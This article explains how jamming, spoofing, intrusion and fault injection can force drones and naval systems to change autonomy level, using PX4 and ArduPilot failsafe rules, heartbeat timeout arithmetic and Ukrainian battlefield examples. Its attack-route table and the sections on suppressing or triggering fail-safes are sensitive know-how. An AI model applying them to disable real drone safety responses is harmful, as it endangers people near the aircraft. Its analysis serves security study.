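# How Cyberattacks and Electronic Warfare Can Force AI Systems to Change Their Level of Autonomy

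## What makes a system change its level of autonomy?

In many machines that run partly on software, the division of work between the machine and its operators can change. A camera drone follows its pilot's steering until the radio link drops, then flies home on its own. A warship's combat system could leave the crew to identify aircraft on a quiet day and take over part of that job on a busy one. A system's *level of autonomy* is how much it is allowed to do without new human input, and an *autonomy trigger* is an input or condition that makes it change that level.

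Designers add most triggers for safety, because radios fail, satellite navigation drops out, people get tired, and a machine that carries on regardless can do a lot of damage. An adversary can often manipulate the inputs these triggers rely on. Jamming the radio link can send a drone home while its pilot still wants it overhead, and faking its position can keep it flying past the point where it should turn back. A *forced transition* is a change in the level of autonomy that an adversary causes by manipulating a trigger.

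### Levels of autonomy

A single autonomy score for a whole weapon would hide differences between its functions. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) found little agreement on what autonomy means, partly because a machine can be autonomous in some functions and wholly dependent on humans in others. They split a weapon into four functions: mobility, navigation, targeting and firing. A precision-guided munition moves and fires autonomously, and in some cases navigates autonomously, but it does not choose its target. Their other example, a Samsung sentry gun, is nearly the opposite. It uses motion detectors to target autonomously, but it does not move, navigate or fire autonomously.

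In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) object to the same confusion in discussions of military AI. They argue that autonomy in particular functions does not make the whole system autonomous, and that anyone who uses the word "autonomy" should specify which functions it covers, within what limits, and how those limits work in operation.

A hypothetical armed quadcopter drone patrols a road, and its functions include navigating, searching, choosing a target and attacking. Its *permission state* is the set of actions that its software may carry out at a given time without new human input. On an ordinary patrol, that set might contain only navigating and searching.

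The phrases in, on and out of "the loop" usually describe a human's role in choosing a target and attacking it. With a human *in the loop*, the operator picks out a truck on the video, and the drone may attack only that truck. With a human *on the loop*, the drone picks out the truck and starts the attack itself, while the operator watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, the drone selects and attacks targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. The wording goes back to a US Defense Department directive, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) summarizes for Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2026) was still using the out-of-the-loop definition in April. However, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington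 think tank CSIS.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* classes "fire and forget" weapons as "in the loop" because a human selected the target, even if nobody can call the weapon back afterwards. "On the loop" control is more demanding because it depends on a working radio link. If the link fails halfway through an attack, the operator can no longer stop it. Unless the software then withdraws the permission to attack, the drone is effectively out of the loop, although nobody decided on that change and the permission state doesn't record it.

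### Commands, faults, time and place

PX4 is open-source autopilot software for drones, and its public manual describes its rules for switching modes. The simplest trigger in PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* is a command from the operator, who can flip a switch to make the drone return home or stop its motors. The result depends on what the drone is doing. The switch that disarms the motors works immediately in the most manual flight modes, but in the autonomous modes it has no effect until the drone has landed.

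Most of the other triggers start a *fail-safe*, a preset behaviour such as hovering, landing or returning that begins when the software detects a fault. The most obvious fault is a *lost link*, when the drone no longer receives its operator's signals. PX4 separately monitors the links to the pilot's hand controller and to the ground station (the computer from which an operator plans and follows the flight), each with its own timeout and response. Users can also switch off the lost-link response in chosen modes, which makes sense for a drone on a preprogrammed route that needs no pilot. As a result, the same loss of signal can make one drone return home while another keeps flying.

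Losing its position estimate makes a drone less autonomous when a pilot is flying it in a mode that needs one. PX4 treats the estimate as invalid when too much time has passed since a sensor last measured speed or position, or, for hovering aircraft, when the estimated error grows too large. On a quadcopter, the autopilot then switches to a simpler mode that holds altitude but not position, and the pilot has to keep the drone in place. A lost link raises the level of autonomy in navigation, because the drone flies home without anyone steering it. An adversary who can cause both faults can therefore raise or lower the drone's autonomy.

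A drone with two satellite receivers can also compare the positions they report. If these differ by more than a set distance for long enough, PX4 reports a fault. By default it only warns the user, who can configure it to return, land or end the flight instead. Sensor disagreement is a useful trigger because it can expose a receiver that still reports a position, but the wrong one. It doesn't work if both receivers are wrong in the same way.

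Time or place can trigger a change in autonomy even when nothing has failed. PX4 can send a drone home after a maximum flight time, an option meant for places where regulations require it. It can also enforce a geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area. The geofence response starts only after the drone has crossed the boundary, so PX4's developers have added an optional inner boundary with a milder response. Both boundaries depend on the drone's estimate of its own position, so anyone who can falsify that estimate can make it appear that the drone has crossed one.

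### Threat density and the operator's condition

A system can also change its level of autonomy when its operator has too much to do, a case PX4's fail-safes don't cover. This idea comes from research on *adaptive automation*, in which a machine takes over work when its operator needs help and hands it back when the help is no longer needed. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* (De Greef and Arciszewski, 2009) develops the idea for a warship's command centre, where the crew works with *tracks*, the system's records of individual aircraft and ships. For each track, someone must determine what it is, whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile, and whether it threatens the ship.

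In this design, the human and the machine both assess every track, and the level of automation determines whose assessment is used. At the lowest level, "advice", the officer can look up the machine's assessment. At "consent", the machine also signals where its assessment differs from the officer's. At "veto", the machine acts on its own assessment but alerts the officer, who can intervene. At "system", the machine takes over the task entirely. The level can differ by task and by track, so the machine could identify the distant airliners while an officer handles the suspicious boat.

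Threat density can trigger a change in autonomy in two ways. A single track can trigger it by crossing a critical range before the crew has responded, for instance before they have engaged a hostile missile or identified an approaching aircraft. The machine then handles that track as a backup. The overall situation can also overload the officer, because there are many tracks or because many of them are hard to judge, and the machine then takes over part of the work.

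The second case requires some measure of overload, and every candidate has problems. Officers could ask for help themselves, but an overloaded officer will probably neglect that extra task. Heart rate and other bodily signals lag behind the workload and can show strain in someone who is coping well. Performance is hard to judge because reaction times vary a lot and significant events are few. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore combined the officer's performance (reaction times and the number of tracks on which human and machine disagree) with an estimate of how demanding the situation should be, based on the number and type of tracks.

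Two experiments tested these factors. In the first, 18 students ran a simplified workstation with 9, 19 or 34 tracks around the ship, of which 1, 7 or 16 behaved in a hostile way. The students rated their workload every 100 seconds, and the ratings rose clearly from each scenario to the next. The second experiment used eight officers and assistants of the Royal Netherlands Navy in a more realistic simulator. Scenarios with smuggling contained more ambiguous tracks than scenarios of traditional warfare, and in them participants reacted more slowly and left more contacts waiting for identification. But they did not rate their workload any higher.

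De Greef and Arciszewski's explanation is that the participants kept their effort comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting more risk outside it. One participant admitted that he should have given the maximum rating for much of the time. If this explanation is right, a trigger that relies on how busy people feel will miss some of the moments when it is needed.

I would not lean hard on eight people, and the researchers took these data from an experiment with another purpose.

 

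The experiment had only eight participants, and the comparison between the two kinds of scenario was a by-product. The main result was that performance clearly improved when the adaptive mode was on. Neither trial included an opponent who adds tracks to the picture to trigger the change in autonomy.

### The switch as a state machine

Engineers usually write such rules as a *state machine*, a list of states together with the conditions that move a system from one to another. Each rule has a monitor that reads some input, a threshold that separates acceptable readings from unacceptable ones, usually a timer, and a resulting mode. Here is a simplified version for the patrol drone, with a pilot at the controls and "return" as the chosen response to a lost link:

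| Current mode | Monitor | Threshold or timer | Resulting mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted flight | Time since the last command arrived | Silence exceeds the timeout | Hold (hover in place) |
| Hold | Arrival of new commands | Commands resume before the delay ends | Piloted flight |
| Hold | Delay timer | Delay ends without new commands | Return |
| Return | Position relative to home | Drone reaches home | Landing |

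When the pilot's commands stop arriving, the drone at first keeps flying on the last stick position it received, which is why PX4's developers want this first timeout to be short. The drone then hovers until a second timer runs out, and then it flies home. The hover gives an intermittent link time to recover, and it gives the pilot time to notice and override the fail-safe by switching modes (moving the sticks is not enough).

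A system may not return to its earlier mode when a fault clears. If PX4's two satellite receivers disagree and then agree again during the hover, the drone resumes its mission. Once it has begun to return or land, however, it continues even if the fault clears. Similarly, in ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, the fail-safe for lost radio control can continue after the signal comes back, until the pilot changes mode, according to *Plane Failsafe Function*. A brief interruption can therefore have a long effect. Some designs also use hysteresis, a stricter threshold for returning to a state than for leaving it, to keep the system from switching rapidly back and forth.

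Triggers can also combine. If several fail-safes start at once, PX4 carries out the most severe response. A response may also need an input that another fault has removed. With the settings above, a piloted quadcopter that loses only its link flies home, and one that loses only its position stays under the pilot's control. If it loses both, it cannot navigate home and the pilot cannot steer it, so it lands or descends where it is.

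*Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues, 2018) describes a more general form of the same switch, called run-time assurance. A simple monitor checks a complex controller and transfers control to a trusted backup when the system nears a safety limit.

### Five missed messages

A drone detects a lost link by tracking the messages it receives. MAVLink, a message format for drones and ground stations, has each side regularly send a short "heartbeat" message to announce its presence. The format does not set the timing, but according to MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, each side of a radio link typically sends one heartbeat a second and treats the other as disconnected after four or five missing messages.

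Suppose a system changes its level of autonomy after losing five messages in a row. If each message has a probability *p* of being lost, independently of the others, the probability of losing a given run of five is *p*^5. On a link that loses 10% of its messages, this is 0.1^5 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. If jamming raises the loss rate to 80%, it is 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33. An eightfold increase in the loss rate therefore makes losing all five messages almost 33,000 times as likely.

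A flight contains many runs of five messages, so the average wait until all five in a run are lost is perhaps more informative. If *p* is the probability of losing a message, the average wait is (1 − *p*^5) / ((1 − *p*) × *p*^5) messages. At one message a second, this is about 31 hours (111,000 messages) with 10% loss and about ten seconds with 80% loss.

A longer timer helps much less against jamming than against accidental message loss. If the rule required ten missed messages instead of five, the average wait for a false alarm would go from 31 hours to about 350 years with 10% loss, but only from ten seconds to 42 with 80% loss. A drone that had really lost its operator would also take twice as long to respond.

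Message losses on a real link are not independent. A drone that passes behind a building loses many messages in a row, so false alarms will be more common than the formula suggests. The timer's designer chose a timeout to suit accidental faults like this. PX4's manual, for example, advises a longer delay for long-range flights so that an intermittent connection does not immediately trigger the fail-safe. But a jammer can push the loss rate outside the range the designer had in mind. Afman and colleagues point out that a drone whose link someone has cut on purpose enters the same safe mode as a drone with a broken radio.

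The count can also miss a real loss of control, because a ground station may keep sending heartbeats after its main program has frozen. MAVSDK, a programming toolkit for MAVLink, has a *Heartbeat Watchdog* that stops the heartbeats when the program stops responding, but it is off by default. Without a check like this, heartbeats indicate that a transmitter works but are rather weak evidence that anyone is in control.

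### How an adversary reaches the inputs

*Jamming* means drowning a signal in interference so that the receiver cannot use it. Satellite navigation is especially vulnerable because its signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, but control and video links can also be jammed. Because jamming cuts off information, it mainly sets off the triggers for a lost link and loss of position.

*Spoofing* means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. A spoofed satellite receiver still reports a position and may show no sign of trouble. The loss-of-position trigger can then fail to activate, while the geofence activates before the drone reaches a boundary or doesn't activate when the drone crosses one.

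An adversary can also capture genuine signals in another place or at an earlier time and rebroadcast them. Because the messages are not forged, authenticating their source may not expose the attack. The receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times, so signals that arrive at the wrong time produce a wrong position.

Network intrusion means breaking into the computers at either end of the link. Afman and colleagues note that ground stations mostly run on ordinary computers and phones, and that users download new drone software from the internet, either of which could give an intruder a way in. An intruder who gets far enough could change the level of autonomy without creating a fault, by sending a command that looks like the operator's. They could also alter the threshold, the timer or the resulting mode, then wait for an ordinary fault to trigger the change.

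## What can an attacker gain by forcing the change?

An attacker can often set off a trigger by one route and suppress it by another. Jamming the control link starts the lost-link response, while false heartbeat messages can stop it from starting even though the operator has lost control. The table lists the main routes to each trigger. The triggers include a low battery, for which PX4 also has a fail-safe.

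| Trigger | Deny the signal | Fake it | Overload it | Alter software or settings | Mislead the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's command | Jam the link so the command never arrives | Send a command that looks like the operator's | Flood the link so real commands get lost | Change what the command does | Give the operator a false reason to send it |
| Lost link | Jam the link | Keep heartbeats coming after control is gone | Flood the link or crash the ground station | Change the timeout or the response | Persuade the operator to switch off the response |
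| Position or sensor fault | Jam satellite navigation or blind a camera | Supply a believable false position | Feed a sensor more than it can process | Change the error limit | Show a false position at the ground station |
| Time or place | Remove the position that the geofence needs | Supply a false time or position | No obvious route | Move the boundary or change the flight timer | Supply a false boundary before the flight |
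| Low battery | No obvious route | Report a false charge level | Keep the drone's computer busy so the battery drains | Change the warning level | Show a false charge level at the ground station |
| Threat density or workload | Hide real tracks | Add false tracks | Add more tracks than the crew can handle | Change the range or workload limit | Distract the crew so they react more slowly |

Several of these routes don't require attacking the drone itself. Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* that operators often store flight paths and no-fly zones in databases, where an intruder could switch off a no-fly zone. They also note that crashing a ground station's program cuts the operator off from every drone the station controls. If those drones share the same lost-link response, they will all change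 mode at roughly the same time.

Attackers also have a known way to create false tracks. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on ADS-B, the system through which aircraft broadcast their identity and position. ADS-B has no built-in way to authenticate a message, so a ground station can display aircraft that do not exist. A warship is harder to deceive than a civilian ground station because its crew can check a broadcast against the ship's own radar.

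### Accidents do not choose their moment

Designers of fail-safes usually ask how often a fault occurs and which response is safest on average. In asking these questions, they assume that faults occur more or less at random.

Suppose a drone hovers when it loses its link, and has a 1% chance of losing it by accident during a 30-minute flight. Hovering is dangerous only during the 18 seconds, or 1% of the flight, when the drone is crossing a defended road. If the fault is equally likely to start at any moment, the chance that it starts over the road is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. An attacker who can see the drone can wait until it reaches the road and then jam the link. If the jamming works half the time, the chance of losing the link over the road is one in two, which is 5,000 times as high, even though the fail-safe is the same.

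Combinations of faults have the same problem. If two independent faults each occur in 1% of flights, both will occur in about one flight out of 10,000, so a designer with limited time could reasonably leave that case for later. An attacker who can jam both signals can cause both faults on the same flight.

Shrestha and colleagues take their likelihood scale from US aviation safety rules. On that scale, a "frequent" event happens at least once in 1,000 operations and an "extremely improbable" one less than once in a billion. The values come from ten years of aviation data. Four students scored each attack and consulted experts where their scores differed by more than one point. A frequency scale suits parts that wear out, but it is less suited to attacks, because their frequency depends on whether somebody has a reason to carry them out, and that can change suddenly.

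### The response is there to study

Unlike an accident, an attack can also be planned around the system's response. An attacker can read the manual and, for PX4 and ArduPilot, the source code, or buy the same drone and watch what it does. Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes the weapons analyst Paul Scharre on this kind of attack. He uses the term "behavioral hacking" for when an enemy exploits a system's predictable behaviour to trick it into acting in a certain way. The enemy doesn't need to break into the system, because the software does what its developers intended.

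Making the response less predictable would make it harder to exploit but would create a serious problem, because other pilots, people on the ground and the drone's own operator all need to know where it will go when the link fails.

*Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (Behzadan, 2017) describes a typical set of responses in which a drone hovers after a temporary fault, returns to base after a persistent one, and destroys itself after a fatal one such as a crash or capture. An attacker who can manipulate the drone's fault detector can therefore trigger these responses.

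Behzadan gives two examples. If a drone hovers when it temporarily loses communications, an adversary can jam the link to keep it in place, where it is easier to shoot down or capture. If a military drone destroys itself on capture, an adversary can make it do so in flight, without using a weapon, by manipulating its sensors to produce the signs of capture.

His argument also applies to the defences. A drone that detects spoofing may hover or return to base, so an attacker could stop the mission even if the false signal doesn't fool the drone.

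Behzadan reports no experiments on these attacks, and he lists manipulation of fault detection among the attacks that researchers had not yet investigated. The hover example requires little more than a drone that follows its published rules. The self-destruct example is much more speculative, because an attacker would have to know which readings the drone treats as signs of capture, and a military has strong reason to keep those secret.

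Vignard adds that the longer an autonomous weapon stays deployed, especially out of contact, the longer an adversary has to find and use a weakness undetected. Its operators may also be slow to notice an attack. Systems that use machine learning sometimes make unexpected but good moves, and operators who are used to this are less likely to take unexpected behaviour as a sign that something is wrong. Vignard's study excludes electronic warfare, so it supports the points about intrusion much better than those about jamming.

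### Forced up or down

An attacker who forces a system to a higher level of autonomy removes a person from a decision at a time that suits the attacker. The gain is modest with a camera drone, because the pilot loses only the view.

The stakes are higher on a warship that uses De Greef and Arciszewski's adaptive design, in which the machine takes over tracks the crew has not dealt with in time. An opponent who keeps the crew busy elsewhere could leave the machine to identify the one aircraft that matters. The machine would apply fixed rules, whereas an officer might become suspicious. This follows from the design, but the researchers did not test it against an opponent.

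Jamming can also increase autonomy over years, by influencing which weapons militaries build. Vignard records the argument that the threat of jamming is a reason to build more autonomous weapons, because an arsenal that needs fewer radio links is more resilient. If a military accepts this argument, its adversary's jammers have influenced a weapon's level of autonomy before the weapon exists. This differs from forcing a transition in flight, and showing that an attacker can raise a weapon's permission to attack during a mission would require much better documented cases.

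The evidence is firmer for attacks that force the level of autonomy down. The attacker usually wants to stop the mission without having to destroy the machine. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes an earlier empirical study of unprotected MAVLink messages. That study confirmed that a remote attacker could disable a drone's mission, or make the drone hover partway through, by sending false messages and floods of messages.

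An attacker can sometimes do damage by triggering a safety response. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) gives the example of ArduPilot's parachute command. A parachute can save a falling drone, but an attacker can endanger a healthy one by sending a valid release command at the wrong time, because MAVLink has no mechanism to enforce preconditions such as a minimum altitude.

### Kept switching, or held in one mode

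In a forced oscillation, an attacker makes a system switch between modes so often that neither is much use. PX4's published rules imply that intermittent interference could keep a drone alternating between piloted flight and the hover that follows a lost link, though no experiment backs this up. The pilot would have control only briefly each time and would have to work out again what the drone was doing, while the battery ran down.

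Yu and colleagues list jamming that switches on and off as an established type, and describe it as less effective than constant jamming at disrupting transmissions. But an attacker who wants a system to oscillate between autonomy levels needs the gaps so that the system can switch back. PX4 limits this oscillation because a drone that has begun to return keeps returning after the fault clears. Other systems' exposure depends mostly on their timing rules.

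Holding a system in one mode is simpler, and it can give the attacker time and a stationary target. Behzadan's hovering drone is the clearest example. Yu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a jammed drone searches for its ground station but cannot reconnect or carry out its mission while the jamming lasts.

Whether an attacker can keep a drone in place by making it hover depends on what the drone is programmed to do next. Jamming the control link alone would not keep a PX4 drone in place for long if it is set to return home after hovering. Behzadan's example therefore applies to drones whose hover has no time limit, or a long one. Choosing the limit is difficult for the designer because a longer hover gives the pilot more time to recover from an accident but also gives an attacker more time to reach the drone.

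Behzadan also describes how a group of drones could keep itself disconnected. Some antennas can reduce their sensitivity in the direction of a jammer. If each drone does this independently, it may also block friendly signals from that direction. An adversary with several moving jammers could exploit this until the group had cut many of its own links. Behzadan presents this as a question for further analysis, and such an attack would be far harder than jamming one drone.

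### Kept from a change it needs

The opposite attack makes the drone carry on when it should stop. In *Glitch in the Sky*, Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether briefly disturbing the power supply of a flight controller's processor could make PX4's fail-safe software malfunction. They chose three fail-safe triggers: a lost radio-control signal, a critically low battery, and a battery low enough to count as an emergency.

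Researchers first simulated faults in the compiled software, then disturbed a real processor from a family that PX4 flight controllers commonly use. They found moments at which a fault could suppress the safety response or replace it with another. A drone that needed to fly home could then carry on until its battery ran out, or stay in the air without anyone in control.

The hardware test differed greatly from an attack on a flying drone. Hsiao and colleagues used a development board and removed part of PX4 to isolate the software they wanted to test. The board also signalled to the test equipment when that software was running, and an attacker could not count on such a signal. For a real attack, they assume that the attacker has already studied an identical flight controller, intercepts the target's controller before it reaches the customer, and hides a small circuit board inside. The study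 shows that the fail-safe software has a weakness but provides less evidence about how likely anyone is to exploit it.

An attacker can prevent a change more easily, for example by spoofing a position inside the geofence, which doesn't require opening the drone.

Vignard asks whether operators could still patch an autonomous weapon, recall it, or at least start a fail-safe shutdown if someone discovered a security flaw while it was on a long deployment with limited communications. If they couldn't, the weapon would keep its permission state even if they wanted to withdraw it, which is worrying even without an attacker.

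### What recent surveys include

*Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) matches 40 attacks on civilian off-the-shelf drones with 43 countermeasures. Its attack table covers jamming, false satellite signals, false MAVLink messages, battery depletion and physical fault injection, but has no entry for manipulating a fail-safe or forcing a change of mode.

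This is partly a matter of classification, since the table lists most of the routes under other names. But the table gives the damage from radio jamming as "service disruption", whether the drone flies safely home, hovers within the attacker's reach or destroys itself. That label doesn't help an operator choose between those responses.

Rout and Kumar also want regulators to be able to send drones commands that enforce airspace rules in real time. There are good reasons for this, such as keeping drones away from a crowd, but it would also create another command trigger that anyone able to imitate the regulator could use.

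Yu and colleagues describe two fail-safes, returning home and self-destruction, as the "last line of defense" for a drone that has lost its ground station and cannot recover the connection. Behzadan treats the same two responses as things an attacker might want to cause. These views are compatible, because a self-destruct mechanism stops the enemy from studying a drone it has captured but also lets the enemy destroy a drone by deceiving it. The mechanism's value depends on whether capture or deception is more likely and on what the enemy would learn from an intact drone.

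Shrestha and colleagues treat an emergency as a separate phase of a drone's operation, with its own preset procedures. The drone may try to recover and continue, or land as safely as it can, and on some missions the procedures include deleting sensitive flight data. An attacker who fakes an emergency could therefore end the flight and, on those missions, erase the data.

The surveys are less reliable on what has happened in practice. Shrestha and colleagues write that an attacker captured an American RQ-170 drone by jamming and faking satellite navigation signals to force it to land. Yu and colleagues, who date the capture in Iran to 2011, say that nobody ever confirmed the method. Without that confirmation, the capture is weak evidence that a forced transition has let an enemy take a military drone.

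### What each outcome demands of the attacker

Rout and Kumar rate the complexity of an attack with a single score for expertise, resources and sophistication. For forced transitions, separate ratings for access, knowledge and precision are more useful, because an attacker may have plenty of one and none of another. The ratings below are estimates based on the cases above.

| Outcome | Access | Knowledge | Precision |
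|---|---|---|---|
| Forced up | Radio range for a drone, or influence over what a ship's crew sees | The conditions that hand work to the machine | Low for a flight home, high for one particular decision |
| Forced down | Radio range, or a way to send messages | Little for jamming, the message format for a false command | Low, unless the moment matters |
| Made to oscillate | Radio range for as long as the effect should last | The timers and the conditions for switching back | High, because the interference has to fit the rules |
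| Held in one mode | Radio range for as long as the hold should last | The preset response and when it ends | Low, but the attacker has to keep going |
| Kept from changing | From radio range to the inside of the machine | The inputs to the trigger, or the exact software | High, because one lapse lets the fail-safe start |

Forcing a system down is easy because many fail-safes start when something is missing, such as a heartbeat or a position, and an attacker can use noise to make a signal go missing. To prevent a fail-safe, the attacker usually has to keep supplying a convincing signal that all is well. If that attempt fails, the drone carries out the fail-safe, as its operator wanted.

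Anyone nearby can see that a drone has stopped and is hovering, but a suppressed fail-safe looks like normal flight. Neither the attacker nor the operator may know whether the attack has worked until the drone should have turned back. This makes preventing a change in autonomy harder to carry out than forcing one, and also harder to notice.

This ranking can reverse when attacks are compared by the effort needed per drone. An attacker has to install the hidden circuit board that Hsiao and colleagues describe in each flight controller separately, and a jammer affects only what is in range. Vignard points out that a software flaw may exist in every weapon of the same class. Finding a flaw that disables a fail-safe could take great skill, but the attacker would have to find it only once.

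## What happens when the control link is jammed?

Jamming a control link takes little knowledge. When the link is lost, the drone follows a response that its designer or user, not the attacker, set in advance. It may hover, land, fly home, continue its route or finish an attack, and each response gives the attacker a different opportunity.

### The designer's options

A drone that hovers becomes the easy target that Behzadan described. A drone that lands can be captured intact, and people who guard sensitive sites count on this. In *DPM*, Chen, Dong and Duan list jamming a drone's control channels to trigger a fail-safe landing among the usual countermeasures, along with projectiles and nets. They also note that if the drone carries a malicious payload, the defenders have landed it inside the area they wanted to protect.

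Returning home saves the drone but gives up the mission, so an adversary can keep drones out of an area for as long as the jammer runs. The flight home could also lead an observer to the launch site. That matters a lot in Ukraine because Russia's Rubicon drone centre has made drone operators a priority target, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

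Many combat drones can't fly home on their own. The typical Ukrainian attack drone is an FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small quadcopter whose pilot wears goggles showing its camera view and usually flies it straight into the target. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months as a volunteer on an FPV team. To keep costs down, the team's drones had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation. When his own side turned on its jammers without warning, the drones fell out of the sky.

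Jamming is less effective against a drone that continues its route after losing the control link. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes navigation software that lets armed drones reach their targets through heavy jamming. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukraine's long-range drones compare camera images with stored satellite and terrain data, on routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints.

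CSIS also describes a simpler version for FPV drones, a "cruise control" that fixes altitude, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed zone. The pilot has to switch it on, so it helps only if the link fails slowly enough for one last command to get through. Until contact returns, the drone flies in a straight line at constant speed, which should make it easier to shoot down.

If the drone finishes its attack without the link, jamming gains the adversary little, and deceiving the drone's camera becomes the better option. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, told Euromaidan Press that Russian forces put tyres and different coats of paint on their aircraft after Ukraine's strikes on Russian air bases in June 2025.

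The Latvian company Origin Robotics, which supplies Ukraine, takes the opposite approach. Its interceptor drone, Blaze, destroys itself if its link breaks, UNIAN reported in August 2026, citing a Business Insider article. An enemy can therefore defeat Blaze by jamming it, but the design prevents an armed interceptor from flying on with no one in control. That is a reasonable trade for a weapon that may operate above the people it protects. A second radio link can postpone any of these choices, but the designer still has to decide what happens when both links fail.

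### The drone that crashed in autonomous mode

In *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones*, Mekdad, Acar and colleagues (2024) tested how the same jamming affects different flight modes of a Crazyflie 2.1, a palm-sized quadcopter. A user steered it in real time in manual mode, while a program on a laptop sent it commands in the mode the researchers called autonomous.

When the researchers jammed the link, the drone stayed stable in the air in manual mode but crashed in autonomous mode. They then hijacked the drone by breaking its link and connecting their own radio. They could take over and fly it in manual mode, but it crashed again in autonomous mode.

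The drone needed radio commands even in autonomous mode, because the program controlling it ran on a laptop on the ground. Jamming therefore cut it off from the laptop as completely as from a human pilot. Mekdad and colleagues attribute the crash to the lack of a safe mode that could have taken over. In manual flight, the drone held the last command until it received another.

Losing the control link would not cause the same crash in a drone that stores its route on board and has a working lost-link response, as PX4 and ArduPilot drones can. It may well cause one in a much larger drone, or a whole fleet, if the flight program runs on a ground computer and the aircraft have no fail-safe of their own. Buyers of "autonomous" drones should therefore ask where the flight program runs.

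Holding the last command is also less safe than it looked in this test, because a drone whose last command was to fly forward at speed would keep flying into whatever was ahead. The test used a single drone with 2022 software, so it demonstrates the mechanism well but doesn't reliably show how other models behave.

### How target lock works

Ukrainian drones with *target lock* can finish an attack after the link fails. CSIS's descriptions of two Ukrainian products, VGI-9 and a module from the company The Fourth Law, give roughly this sequence:

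1. The pilot flies the drone to the area by radio and searches the video for a target.
2. The pilot confirms the target and marks it. When The Fourth Law demonstrated its module to CSIS, the pilot flipped a switch and a red square appeared around a moving truck.
3. The software takes over the steering. In The Fourth Law's module, one algorithm tracks the truck, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline.
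4. While the link lasts, a VGI-9 pilot can still make small corrections, for instance to aim at a weaker part of a tank.
5. If the link fails, the drone continues towards the marked target.

The permission state changes at step 2, while the link still works, because the drone may now attack one particular object as well as fly. If jamming then cuts the link, the software gains no further permission, but the pilot can no longer correct the attack or call it off. In the Congressional Research Service's terms, the human is still "in the loop", as with a fire-and-forget weapon.

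Target lock works best against small jammers placed near the target. According to CSIS, Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach a few hundred metres, while target recognition works from about a kilometre away in combat. The pilot can therefore lock on before the drone enters the jammer's range. A drone flying at, say, 20 metres a second would cross the last 300 metres in 15 seconds, during which the pilot could not call off the attack.

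Jamming over a wider area is harder to overcome because it can cut the link before the pilot has found a target to lock on to. The drone then needs cruise control or its own navigation to get through the jammed area, or software that finds the target without the pilot.

Links also fail without any jamming, so pilots would want target lock even if Russia had no jammers. Jajcay's team often lost the signal as a drone descended behind hills or buildings. Pilots sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped that inertia would carry it the rest of the way. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now works as an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that Ukraine's Hornet attack drone can lose its Starlink satellite connection in a steep dive.

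### Does jamming make drones more autonomous?

Vignard recorded the argument that jamming is a reason to build more autonomous weapons, and in 2018 the journalist Kelsey Atherton explained how jamming leads to more autonomy. Jamming reduces how much data a remote machine can exchange with its operators, so the machine has to do more by itself, and its operators supervise it instead of flying it. One of Atherton's examples was CODE, a US military research programme on groups of drones, which told developers to assume a connection about as fast as a 1990s modem. Paul Scharre estimated that this might carry a snapshot of a military object every two seconds, which is enough for some supervision but not for piloting.

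The war in Ukraine only partly supports this argument, because both armies also responded to jamming without increasing autonomy. One way is to improve the radio. According to CSIS, the US company Shield AI sent reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2024 that relied mainly on changing frequencies and stronger links.

Another option is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Nobody can jam the cable, and the pilot keeps full control until impact. But the cable can snag, and Jajcay writes that a drone with ten kilometres of it cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one.

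For a while, fibre-optic drones did better than AI-guided ones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that both armies had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and produced more fibre-optic ones instead. Euromaidan Press (2025) quoted a sceptic, Goncharuk, as saying that fibre optics had proved far more effective than AI targeting, which "often failed to handle edge cases".

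Target lock then became more widely used. A 2026 commentary in Trench Art says it came into large-scale use on FPV drones in 2025 and on mid-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026, and argues that it has largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay. The Kyiv Independent calls it fairly standard on FPV drones but says the software has long remained fairly simple. Russia also has such drones. Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press that a Russian operator still chooses the target, but the drone can increasingly pursue it without help.

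Reliable numbers are scarce. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. A Ukrainian source told The Strategist that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use at the front, but that is the number of products, some of which may exist in very small numbers.

### Who picks the target?

In most accounts, a person picks the target. Zhluktenko said that all the systems now in the field keep a human in the loop to a large extent. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said that one company had automated 95% of the engagement for an interceptor drone, but that an operator still chose the target and gave the order to attack.

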